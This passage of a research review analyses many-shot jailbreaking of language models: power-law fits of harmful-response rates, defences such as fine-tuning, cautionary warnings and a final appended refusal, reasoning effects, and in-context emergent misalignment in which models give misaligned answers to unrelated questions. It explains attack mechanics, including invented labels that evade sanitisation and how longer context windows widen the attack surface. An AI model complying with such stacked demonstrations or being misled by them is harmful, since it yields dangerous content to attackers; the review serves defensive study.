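| Harmful requests, as in training | 44–46% | 2% | 1% | 2–3% |
| Harmful requests, first new set | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, second new set | 21–22% | 4% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Insults, as in training | 96–97% | 0–3% | 54–73% | 1–2% |

These rates avoid the problem with long prepared answers, and the effect of fine-tuning is far too large to be due to chance. With 100 answers per cell, though, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. Because the model always gave its most likely answer, the test also couldn't detect harmful answers that would appear only occasionally under ordinary sampling.

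### Checks on harmless use

A model that refused everything would pass all of these tests, so Ackerman and Panickssery also gave both versions requests from OR-Bench, a public benchmark. Of these, 200 were harmful and 200 only looked harmful. Fine-tuning significantly reduced refusals of the harmless requests without reducing refusals of the harmful ones.

The researchers tested in-context learning by showing the model 1 to 64 examples that turned strings of ones and zeros into "odds" and "evens", with no instructions. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. This is encouraging, although the training set included number-sequence puzzles in a similar format. The result is weaker evidence about tasks whose demonstrations look more like a conversation, where training against many-shot prompts seems most likely to do damage.

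The fine-tuned model scored 7.73 out of 10 for general conversation, against 7.85 for the original model, a difference well within the margin of error. When the judges compared two answers side by side in long, friendly conversations, they preferred the original model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. When the judges saw one answer at a time, they found no significant difference in appropriateness.

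Ackerman and Panickssery tried two other approaches but left them out of the final method. Adding vectors to the model's activations, to help it tell its own turns from a user's imitation of them, either had no effect or disrupted normal processing. Including the imitation assistant's turns in training flattened the curves strongly, but they judged it too dangerous because the model might be learning the behaviour in those turns.

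### Why the two training studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery credit their result mainly to the training examples with invented labels. They say that without these examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that sanitisation helped partly because the small model did not understand the unfamiliar labels. That would fit the formatting test on Claude 2.0, a more capable model, where changing the labels seemed, if anything, to make the attack more effective.

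The studies also differ in the range of prompt lengths, which may matter more. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, whereas the later study trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on up to 48, so none of its test prompts were longer than the longest training prompts. Fine-tuning may flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, and the curve may start falling again beyond them.

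Length can't easily explain everything, since Anil and colleagues report an unchanged exponent over their whole range, including the lengths used in training. The models, data and training methods also differed. The flattening agrees with Arora and colleagues' experiments on small artificial models, where enough fine-tuning kept a behaviour suppressed despite demonstrations.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to estimate where their defence would fail. They judged that jailbreaks on the harmful requests used in training begin at an NLL of around 1 per token. They projected that the fine-tuned model would reach this level at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which is about four times the 8,192-token context window they give for the model.

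Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists a much larger context length of 128K tokens, and the technical report on the model family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also describes a window of up to 128K. The smaller figure seems to belong to the previous generation. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list 8K for Llama 3 8B and test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 256 shots.

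The study's prompts held 48 shots in roughly 8,000 tokens, so the full window would hold around 750 shots. The projected point of failure therefore lies about a quarter of the way through the window. Ackerman and Panickssery list the small window as a limitation and suggest that training on longer attacks could fix any weakness to them. With the correct window, they could have tested on the same model whether longer attacks succeed and whether training on them helps.

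The projection is also very uncertain. It matches the slope of −0.013 found with invented labels, at which the NLL falls from its intercept to 1 after 7.7 doublings, or about 210 shots. The slope with standard markers, −0.011, gives about 550 shots, with a range of about 210 to 2,200 from the slope's margin of error alone.

The threshold is also doubtful. With invented labels, the untuned model's NLL at 48 shots was already slightly below 1, yet 99% of its answers were appropriate. With standard markers, the NLL was only slightly lower, but about 45% of answers were inappropriate. The same NLL per token evidently corresponds to different harmful-response rates under different labels, so testing whether the defence holds would require sampling answers at several hundred shots.

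### Meta's training against 256-shot prompts

Meta had already fine-tuned its models on examples in which unsafe demonstrations were followed by safe behaviour. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this significantly reduced the rate of unsafe answers, "effectively neutralizing" longer attacks even at 256 shots, with little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

The published evidence is limited. The test gave the model a synthetic chat history of unsafe questions and answers, followed by an unrelated final request. Meta reports results for its largest model (405 billion parameters) and two unnamed competitors. It doesn't show how the rate of harmful responses changed with the number of shots, so readers can't tell whether the training raised the intercept or flattened the slope. The benchmark is internal, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* acknowledges that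 outsiders can't reproduce the results.

The choice of final request may also have made the test easier. On Claude 2.0, demonstrations from other topics were usually less effective than matching ones, and a narrow set of them could fail. Meta had no borderline harmless requests for the many-shot test either, so it did not measure false refusals there, and its statement about them must come from other tests.

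Results on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the family, don't fit the word "neutralizing". Ackerman and Panickssery tested the version Meta released after its own safety training. Without further tuning, it gave inappropriate answers to about 45% of one set of harmful requests after 48 shots. Chen and colleagues measured a peak of 63.5% on the same model. The 405-billion-parameter model may resist far better, or Meta's benchmark may be easier, but the claim clearly doesn't extend to every model in the release.

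### Warnings and refusals added to the prompt

A company that runs a model can also change the prompt before the model reads it. This requires no training and works alongside classifiers that screen incoming text. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and prompts of 8 to 205 shots.

The In-Context Defense, proposed by Wei and colleagues, places demonstrations of refusals before the user's text. Anil and colleagues tested it with 20 demonstrations, using refusals written by Claude 2.0. Against a 205-shot attack, it lowered the harmful-response rate only from 61% to 54%. If the two rates came from separate samples of 256 answers, a difference of that size could easily be chance. It might be possible to add more refusals as attacks grow longer, but Anil and colleagues consider this impractical.

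The other defence, the Cautionary Warning Defense, adds a paragraph before the user's text and a short reminder after it. The paragraph tells the model that the question may be a trick and that it is free to refuse. The defence cut the rate to 2% at 205 shots and kept it low at every length tested.

According to the paper's main text, these questions came from the deception category, but according to an appendix, they came from all the harm categories. The appendix looks more accurate, because the undefended rate of 61% is close to the 59% average of the four categories at 205 shots, while deception alone had reached 73%.

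With the warning, Claude 2.0's average rate of harmful responses at 205 shots was 2%, about the same as at 16 shots without it. That is a large improvement, but these rates aren't enough to determine whether the warning changed the intercept of −ln(rate), the exponent or both. If it raised only the intercept, and the exponent stayed at the 0.76 estimated for deception, the rate would be below 1 in 10,000 at 64 shots, 2% at 205 and 50% at about 2,000. A flatter curve could also give 2% at 205 shots, and the two would be hard to tell apart with 256 answers per length.

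At the roughly 270 tokens per shot in these tests, 2,000 shots would take about 540,000 tokens. That is too long for Claude 2.0's context window but fits in a million-token window. Measuring the NLL with the warning included would have helped to distinguish the two cases. Anil and colleagues also leave the effect on harmless requests for future work, and a warning that invites refusal could plausibly lead the model to refuse some of them.

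### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, adds one harmful question and a refusal after the user's final request. This exchange is the same for every model and attack. The researchers tested SafeEnd on two benchmarks of harmful requests and used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the answers. The table gives the harmful-response rates for many-shot prompts.

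| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

The paper labels these rates as 32-shot results, but they don't quite match its test of different shot counts. In that test, Qwen's undefended rate was 22.0% at 32 shots and reached 39.5% only at 256, while Llama's peaked at 63.5% at 64 shots. The table may give each model's highest rate instead of its 32-shot rate. The defence still has a large effect on the two small models and a modest one on the others, which had much less room to improve.

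With SafeEnd, the rates from 32 to 256 shots never exceeded about 4% on Llama and Qwen, or 2.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, so longer prompts evidently gave the attack little help over that range. As with the warning, however, the NLL can still be falling when the rate is low. In the table, the remaining rates are also similar, at 3.5% to 4.5% for models whose undefended rates ranged from 10% to 75%. False alarms by the classifier, or a few requests that it always flags, could account for some of them.

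The refusal's effect depended mostly on its position. On Llama, the HarmBench rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the demonstrations and 4.2% with it at the end. This helps to explain why the In-Context Defense, which put its refusals first, failed on Claude 2.0. It also suggests that the short reminder at the end may account for much of the cautionary warning's effect, though nobody has tested the warning's two halves separately.

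The simplest theories of the curve don't easily explain this result. Under either an attention head that attends equally to every shot or Bayesian updating on independent demonstrations, a refusal should have the same effect wherever it appears, and one refusal among dozens of harmful answers should make little difference. Models seem to give extra weight to the most recent exchange, or to treat it as a sign that the conversation has changed.

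Chen and colleagues argue instead that demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning. Each harmful answer, they suggest, pushes the model's internal representation of the final request away from the region associated with refusal. They observed this drift in two models as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 16. On their account, the added refusal pushes the representation back.

Their mathematics doesn't fully support this account. The formula for the shift in the representation averages the push of the N demonstrations, so the shift would not keep growing as more similar demonstrations were added. In this account, the refusal also changes the representation of a request that comes before it, which can't happen in a model that computes each token only from earlier text. The refusal can affect only what the model writes afterwards, though that may well be enough for the defence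 to work.

With SafeEnd, none of the four models lost more than 0.7 points on any of the seven benchmarks of ordinary tasks. Llama's score fell from 78.1 to 77.8 on school mathematics problems and from 27.0 to 26.8 on LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. These results make it unlikely that harmless answers generally occur because the model has lost track of the user's request, which is no longer the last question in the prompt, though this might explain some of them.

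SafeEnd raised wrongful refusals only slightly on Llama, from 9.0% to 9.2% on one set of harmless requests and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. On Qwen, they rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on the first set but doubled on the second, from 1.6% to 3.2%. SafeEnd added 0.05 seconds to the processing time of a 64-shot prompt. MUSE, which retrains the model on multi-turn conversations, reduced Llama's many-shot rate on HarmBench only to 25.0% and raised its wrongful refusals on the first set to 28.0%.

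### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these experiments did not adapt the attack prompts to the defence. Ackerman and Panickssery came closest to testing an adapting attacker, since they invented labels like those someone might use to get around sanitisation. But they created those labels in advance, included the same kind in the training set, and didn't search for prompts that would defeat the finished model.

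Chen and colleagues also tested SafeEnd against three other attacks. Two of these adjust to the model's replies during a conversation, and their harmful-response rates fell to zero. But the attacks were not designed to get around SafeEnd, and Chen and colleagues list more adaptive adversaries as future work. Meta's test used a synthetic history, and Anil and colleagues tested their warning only against the standard many-shot prompts.

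An attacker who knows about a defence could change the curve again. If a defence has doubled C but left α at 0.5, any change to the prompt that halves C returns the number of shots needed to its original value. A defence that has reduced the slope to zero doesn't have this weakness, provided the slope stays at zero for the altered prompts. To test this, researchers would have to let someone with full knowledge of the defence attack the defended model, then measure the curve again with the prompts that worked best.

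## Independent tests and developers' reports across models

Most of the evidence for the power law comes from models released by the end of 2023, including the five that Anil and colleagues compared. Tests of newer models mostly measure how often sampled responses are harmful. They show that demonstrations still make several of these models more likely to comply, but they rarely include enough prompt lengths to establish what formula the increase follows.

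### Seven multimodal models with up to 12 demonstrations

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (September 2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. The models were Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Each prompt contained 0, 4, 8 or 12 harmful demonstrations using text, images or both, and GPT-5 judged the answers.

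The table gives average rates over five runs for the text prompts. The last three columns, calculated from those rates, show how much each group of four demonstrations added to the log-odds of a harmful answer.

| Model | 0 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 12 shots | Log-odds added, 0 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.0% | 52.0% | 63.8% | 71.6% | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
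| Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.6% | 46.2% | 57.6% | 63.1% | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5% | 43.5% | 53.1% | 61.7% | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 20.8% | 40.6% | 49.3% | 60.3% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-VL | 21.6% | 43.5% | 50.2% | 61.7% | 1.03 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 46.9% | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 37.6% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

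The rates rose at every step for every model and all three kinds of prompt. The standard deviation between runs was about 1 to 3 points, so chance can't explain the overall rise.

These curves start much higher than Claude 2.0's, which stayed near zero up to 8 shots. One reason is that the researchers adversarially altered the final requests, so the models often complied without any demonstrations. The main set of requests also covers 13 categories from OpenAI's usage policies, including unauthorised legal, financial and medical advice, which models may refuse less consistently than requests about weapons. The higher rates therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 is easier to jailbreak than Claude 2.0 was.

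Within the Qwen family, larger models had lower rates at every number of demonstrations, but the demonstrations raised the log-odds more in the two larger models (by about 1.8 over 12 shots) than in the two smaller ones (1.4 to 1.5). These results may be compatible with the finding by Anil and colleagues that larger models need fewer shots, because a larger model can start out safer and still respond more strongly to each demonstration.

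### How well posterior reweighting explains the rates

The study explains the rise with a version of the Bayesian account described earlier, in which a harmful mode with a starting weight of λ competes with a safe mode. If each harmful demonstration adds α on average, the log-odds of the harmful mode after k of them are

L = ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + kα

The harmful-response rate is then

p_s + (p_h − p_s)·σ(L)

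where σ is the logistic function, and p_s and p_h are the rates of harmful answers in the safe and harmful modes. If p_s is near 0 and p_h is near 100%, every group of four demonstrations should add the same amount to the log-odds in the table. Instead, for six of the seven models, the first four added more than the next eight combined.

The theory could explain this slowdown in two ways. A p_h well below 100% would compress the upper end of the curve, and similar demonstrations could add less evidence than distinct ones. The study includes a redundancy term for the second effect, but the formula it fits to the data leaves out both.

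Another experiment kept the number of demonstrations at eight and varied the share that were harmful. With text prompts, GPT-5.4's rate was 12.2% when a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, 28.6% at half, 34.8% at three-quarters and 35.7% when all were harmful. Qwen3-VL-8B's rates at the same shares were 25.8%, 38.5%, 50.3% and 53.1%. The rate rose with the harmful share for every model, but the increase from three-quarters to all was always smaller than the increase from a quarter to half.

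Together, the two experiments give a rough measure of how much harmless demonstrations help. Going from zero to four harmful demonstrations raised the text rates by 15 to 22 points. Prompts with four harmless and four harmful demonstrations had rates only 1 to 8 points lower than prompts with the four harmful ones alone. Harmless demonstrations seem to count as evidence for the safe mode, as the theory predicts, but they have much less effect than harmful ones.

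Spreading the demonstrations over several turns of a conversation gave a similar pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B's text rate was 23.7% after one demonstration, 28.8% after two, 38.2% after four and 47.1% after eight. The last two figures are 5 to 6 percentage points lower than with a single prompt. The rate fell slightly in one case, from 36.3% at four demonstrations to 35.3% at eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash with text.

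The study tested its formula, a logistic curve, by fitting it to some of the measurements and predicting the rest. The inputs were the number of harmful demonstrations, their share, the strength of the adversarial alterations and the number of harm categories. The typical error on the held-out measurements was 3.5 percentage points, only slightly more than the variation between runs.

That is good evidence that the rates change smoothly and predictably within the tested range, but it doesn't establish that they follow a logistic curve. The study does not compare that curve with a power law, and it includes only three positive shot counts, the same as the number of parameters in the power law. A more demanding test would fit the curve to the rates at 4 to 12 demonstrations and use it to predict the rate at 64.

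The researchers also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B and found that two clusters described its internal representations better than one, three or four. This fits the theory, but a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies could produce two clusters even if it doesn't combine evidence according to Bayes' theorem.

### More reasoning before the answer

Some newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protected two of these models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, against many-shot prompts. OpenAI had not trained either model to resist such prompts.

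Most of the many-shot tests used arithmetic and other mathematics problems. In each prompt, the researchers told the model to ignore a marked block of text, which they filled with demonstrations of wrong answers. Depending on the test, the demonstrated answer was always 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The researchers measured the attack's length in tokens.

Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed length, their success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. The main exception to this decline was when the attack's target was seven times the correct answer. That attack failed when the model reasoned very little, succeeded more often with somewhat more reasoning, and then less often as reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that with very little reasoning, the model lacked enough computation to follow the pattern.

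Reasoning can interrupt the pattern, as one published example shows. The prompt contained 22 demonstrations in which the answer was always 42, and an instruction to ignore them. The model's written reasoning first listed 42 as a possible answer, then cited the instruction and rejected 42 as incorrect.

Results on harmful requests were less clear. Many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time on misuse questions from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and up to 25% of the time on a reworded version of the same questions. Longer reasoning did not clearly help. When the researchers read the flagged answers, they found it often debatable whether an answer broke the rules. One gave only a general account of how people had plagiarised academic work in the past.

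The arithmetic results are therefore only indirect evidence about harmful compliance. An arithmetic problem has one correct answer that the model can work out, and the prompt clearly identified the text to ignore. With a harmful request, the model has to apply a policy that may be vague, and nothing in the prompt marks the demonstrations as untrustworthy.

Zaremba and colleagues present the results as heat maps, with the amount of reasoning on one axis and the length of the attack on the other. The underlying data could show whether reasoning raises the intercept of the curve or reduces its exponent, though the maps don't show this directly. Suppose the success rate is exp(−C·n^(−α)) and reasoning changes only C. If α is 0.5, an attack always needs about 11 times as many shots to succeed half the time as to succeed a tenth of the time, however long the model reasons. If reasoning lowered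 α to 0.25, that ratio would grow to about 122. Comparing the 10% and 50% contours on the map would therefore distinguish the two effects.

At most settings, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of problems with the longest reasoning than on problems with a typical amount, so more reasoning is not always safer in individual cases. The prompt can also change how long a model reasons, so the setting a developer chooses doesn't fully determine how well the model is protected.

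Later work on other kinds of attack suggests that the benefit of longer reasoning varies between models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but made them less robust when the attacker could access the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so reasoning would supplement safety training rather than replace it.

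In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), turning on reasoning lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast by almost 45 percentage points in an otherwise identical test. This was not a many-shot test, but it shows that a model's name alone doesn't identify what researchers tested.

### Bad advice that affects unrelated answers

Demonstrations can also change a model's answers to harmless questions. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns a narrow bad behaviour and then behaves badly in unrelated situations. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues later found that demonstrations in the prompt can cause it too, and attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context.

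In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight examples of either risky financial advice or reckless sports advice in the prompt, then asked 64 questions, 35 of them with no connection to money, physical risk, health or crime. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to 30.6% of the 64 questions after the financial examples and 32.3% after the sports examples. On the 35 unrelated questions, the rates were almost as high, at 28.6% and 31.4%.

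The effect depended on how the prompt presented the examples. When the same bad advice appeared as excerpts from documents instead of as an assistant's earlier answers, Gemini's rates fell below 1%. Harmful text in a long prompt is therefore not enough to produce the effect, and a count of shots should not include harmful passages from documents.

Other models gave misaligned answers much less often. Grok 4.1's rate was 10.9% after the financial examples and 12.5% after examples of false beliefs. Kimi K2.5's rates were 1.6% and 6.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but each model gave only 32 answers per condition. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, roughly Grok's rate.

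Unexpectedly, the difference between demonstrations and documents on Gemini was largest with two to eight financial examples. It shrank in longer prompts because the model refused more often. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

Many-shot jailbreaking rises steadily, whereas this rate rises and then falls, which a power law cannot describe. But Liu and colleagues measured whether bad advice spread to other topics, not whether the model answered more requests like those in the prompt. A long run of reckless advice may make the prompt easier to recognise as harmful, which could explain the fall, but their results don't establish this.

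### What published tests report about prompt length

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all published many-shot tests of their own models, but in different forms. The next table compares their tests with those by other researchers.

| Test | Models | Prompt lengths | Form of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Claude 2.0 and four others | Up to 256 shots | NLL curves with a fitted power law, and rates at several lengths |
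| Meta | Llama 3 405B and two unnamed competitors | Up to 256 shots | Rates with no breakdown by length |
| Zaremba and colleagues | o1-mini and o1-preview | Measured in tokens | Heat maps of success rates by length and amount of reasoning |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 48 shots | NLL curves with fitted slopes, and rates at the longest lengths |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and others | Up to 256 shots | Rates at several lengths, and a main comparison at one |
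| Multimodal study | Seven models | Up to 12 shots | Rates at four lengths, with a fitted logistic curve |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro and others | Mostly 8 examples, up to 128 | Rates of misaligned answers to other questions |

Only the tests by Anil and colleagues and by Ackerman and Panickssery include NLL curves. Unlike Anil and colleagues, Ackerman and Panickssery divide the NLL by the number of tokens in the answer, so the two studies' curves can't go on the same axis without conversion.

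Not all of the newer results show a steady increase in the rate of harmful responses. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's rate without defenses peaked at 64 shots. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) also found no steady rise as prompts grew to 128,000 tokens. A single result at 32 or 256 shots could therefore miss the number of shots at which a model is most vulnerable.

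Newer models seem to resist jailbreaks better overall. *JailMeter* (2026) used one evaluator to test 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and found that success rates generally fell from older to newer models. For some methods, the rates were also far below those in the original papers. But it compared attack methods, not prompt lengths, so it doesn't show whether the curves have become flatter.

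The same paper reports that smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates because they couldn't follow complicated instructions and gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers. A low rate can therefore reflect limited ability instead of successful safety training, and that protection may disappear in a more capable model.

A model's resistance to jailbreaks also varies by topic. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described a model that his team jailbroke in about 5 hours on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but in about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. He attributed the difference to how much effort companies put into protecting particular areas. A strong result in a developer's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, may therefore apply only to the topics tested.

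### Obstacles to comparing curves

Many companies don't release the token probabilities needed for an NLL curve, so outsiders have to rely on the models' sampled answers. Chen and colleagues note that these probabilities were unavailable for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two commercial models in their main tests.

Reasoning creates a further problem even when the probabilities are public. In a reasoning model, the probability of an answer a to a prompt x depends on all the reasoning r that the model might write first:

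P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x)·P(a | x, r)

The sum covers every possible piece of reasoning, so one forward pass can't calculate it. If researchers put a prepared answer directly after the question, they measure the model in a situation that doesn't occur in normal use. To estimate the real probability, they have to sample many pieces of reasoning, calculate the probability of the answer after each one, and average those probabilities.

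They must average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. For example, if half of the reasoning samples lead to a 90% chance of the harmful answer and half to a 0.01% chance, the overall probability is 45% and the NLL is 0.80. Averaging the two NLLs instead gives 4.66, which corresponds to a probability of less than 1%.

Sampled rates avoid this problem, but they depend on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured one type of attack on three open models. The average success rate was 96.0% when they searched the answers for keywords and 2.7% when a language model scored the same kind of attack with StrongREJECT's instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

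A judge's accuracy can vary even within a single study. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, an automatic judge identified about 85% of the answers that people had labelled misaligned. In a smaller sample from their other experiments, chosen partly to include difficult cases, it identified only 14 of 34.

Shots also differ in length. Claude 2.0's misuse demonstrations took roughly 270 tokens each, while the bad financial and sports advice used by Liu and colleagues averaged only about 34 words an answer. Sometimes a simple conversion is possible. If every shot has ℓ tokens and the prompt has T tokens of demonstrations in total, then n = T/ℓ and

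C·n^(−α) = C·ℓ^α·T^(−α)

Plotting against tokens instead of shots leaves the exponent α the same and multiplies the intercept by ℓ^α, where ℓ is the number of tokens per shot. With 270 tokens per shot and an exponent of 0.5, the intercept becomes about 16 times larger. But if the average shot length changes as the prompt grows, the exponent changes too.

Finally, a test of a commercial product may measure more than the model. In their post of April 2024, Anil and colleagues said that Anthropic had already added mitigations to its systems. Suppose a filter outside the model blocks 90% of the harmful responses at every prompt length. Like a judge that misses harmful answers, the filter adds a constant to −ln(rate), here 2.3, which looks exactly like a floor in the model's curve. If the filter detects long attacks more easily than short ones, the measured rate could fall with more shots while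 the model becomes more compliant. Users benefit from the filter either way, but the curve no longer describes the model, and it would change if someone found a way past the filter.

### What a comparable report would include

A report that others could compare with earlier results would give the harmful-response rate at zero shots and then at shot counts that roughly double, up to the longest prompt the model accepts. It would state the average tokens per shot at each length and whether the demonstrations covered the same topic as the final request. It would also identify the exact model version, its temperature and reasoning settings, and any safeguards outside the model.

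The report would need to include the judge's instructions or code, the definition of a harmful answer, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, reported separately for short and long prompts. It would also need to state how many answers the researchers sampled for each request and whether one harmful answer among several counted as a success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend much the same and also suggest reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts.

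Measuring low rates of harmful answers requires a large sample. To measure a rate of 5% to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, researchers need about 1,800 independent answers. To show that a rate is below 1%, they need about 380 answers, none of them harmful. Answers to the same request are not fully independent, so a test report should give the number of different requests as well as the number of answers.

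Any fitted curve needs uncertainty intervals for its parameters. Suppose that the rate is 5% at 16 shots and 40% at 64, each from 256 independent answers. If −ln(rate) follows a power law without a floor, the exponent is 0.85, with a 95% margin of about 0.17. Quadrupling the number of answers halves that margin. Two points can't test the formula, so a report would also need more prompt lengths, a comparison with at least one other formula, and a prediction for longer prompts left out of the fit. If the developer can calculate the NLL of a short, fixed answer, publishing its NLL at each prompt length beside the rates would allow a direct comparison with the 2024 results.

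## Longer context windows and the attack surface

Anil and colleagues conclude that very long contexts give attackers a new attack surface, or more ways to influence a model. A longer window holds more demonstrations, and on the fitted curve more demonstrations make a harmful answer more likely. This matters in practice only if the trend continues beyond the measured lengths, the model uses all that text, and the attacker can get the prompt past any safeguards outside the model. A separate claim is that length itself weakens refusals, whatever the text contains.

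### How many demonstrations fit

GPT-3's context window held about 2,000 tokens in 2020. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) lists windows of 128,000 to 2 million tokens for the four models tested.

The longest misuse prompts that Anil and colleagues tested held 205 shots in nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens a shot. (The earlier estimate of 270 tokens came from dividing the same total by 256 shots, but the published misuse rates stop at 205.) At 340 tokens a shot, a million tokens hold about 2,900 shots, 14 times as many. If K is 0, this increase divides the NLL by 14^α, which is about 2.2 when α is 0.3.

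The next table repeats this calculation for several windows, starting from 70,000 tokens. It uses two exponents, an illustrative 0.3 and the 0.76 fitted earlier to −ln(rate) for Claude 2.0's deception category.

| Window in tokens | Example | Shots that fit | NLL divided by, α = 0.3 | −ln(rate) divided by, α = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 380 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 400,000 | GPT-5 | 1,200 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
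| 1 million | GPT-4.1-nano | 2,900 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| 2 million | Grok 4 Fast | 5,900 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 10 million | Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 | 29,000 | 4.4 | 43 |

The effect on the harmful-response rate depends on where the rate starts. The following table shows the rates forecast at 2,900 shots for three starting rates at 205 shots. The first starting rate is hypothetical, and the other two are Claude 2.0's rates for violent requests and deception. In the last column, −ln(rate) cannot fall below half its value at 205 shots, however many shots are added.

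| Rate at 205 shots | α = 0.3 | α = 0.76 | α = 0.3, with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 54% | 4% |
| 39% | 65% | 88% | 51% |
| 73% | 87% | 96% | 79% |

If a model already complies with most requests, a longer window can't raise its compliance rate much. The largest relative increase is for the model that complied only 1% of the time, so a defence that looks adequate at 70,000 tokens could fail at a million. But forecasts of that model's compliance rate range from 4% to 54%, depending on an exponent and a floor that researchers have measured poorly or not at all.

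The number of shots that fit also depends on their length. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 question-answer pairs, averaging roughly 1,000, 250 and 64 tokens each. With the shortest pairs, its tests used ten times as many shots as the misuse tests on Claude 2.0, in a window less than twice as long.

### What happened at 128,000 tokens

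The study tested six open models from the Llama and Qwen families on 50 harmful requests. The researchers chose requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o refused when the prompt contained no demonstrations. They repeated each test five times, with the demonstrations in a different order each time, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers, which it did with about 96% accuracy. The table gives the average rates for prompts that opened with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot.

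| Model | 64 shots, 16,000 tokens | 128 shots, 32,000 tokens | 256 shots, 64,000 tokens | 512 shots, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 1.6% | 10.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% |

Two models changed from mostly refusing to mostly complying when the prompt doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. A developer who had stopped testing at 64,000 tokens would have missed the change. The two smaller Llama models never complied, so filling the context window doesn't guarantee that the attack works.

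The jump is too steep for the power law that fitted Claude 2.0's deception rates. Between 256 and 512 shots, −ln(rate) fell with a slope of 4.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.76 for Claude 2.0. The temperature of zero could partly explain the jump, because at that setting a small change in probability can turn a refusal into compliance. The jump also comes at the end of the models' windows, which Arora and colleagues excluded from their tests because many models deteriorated there.

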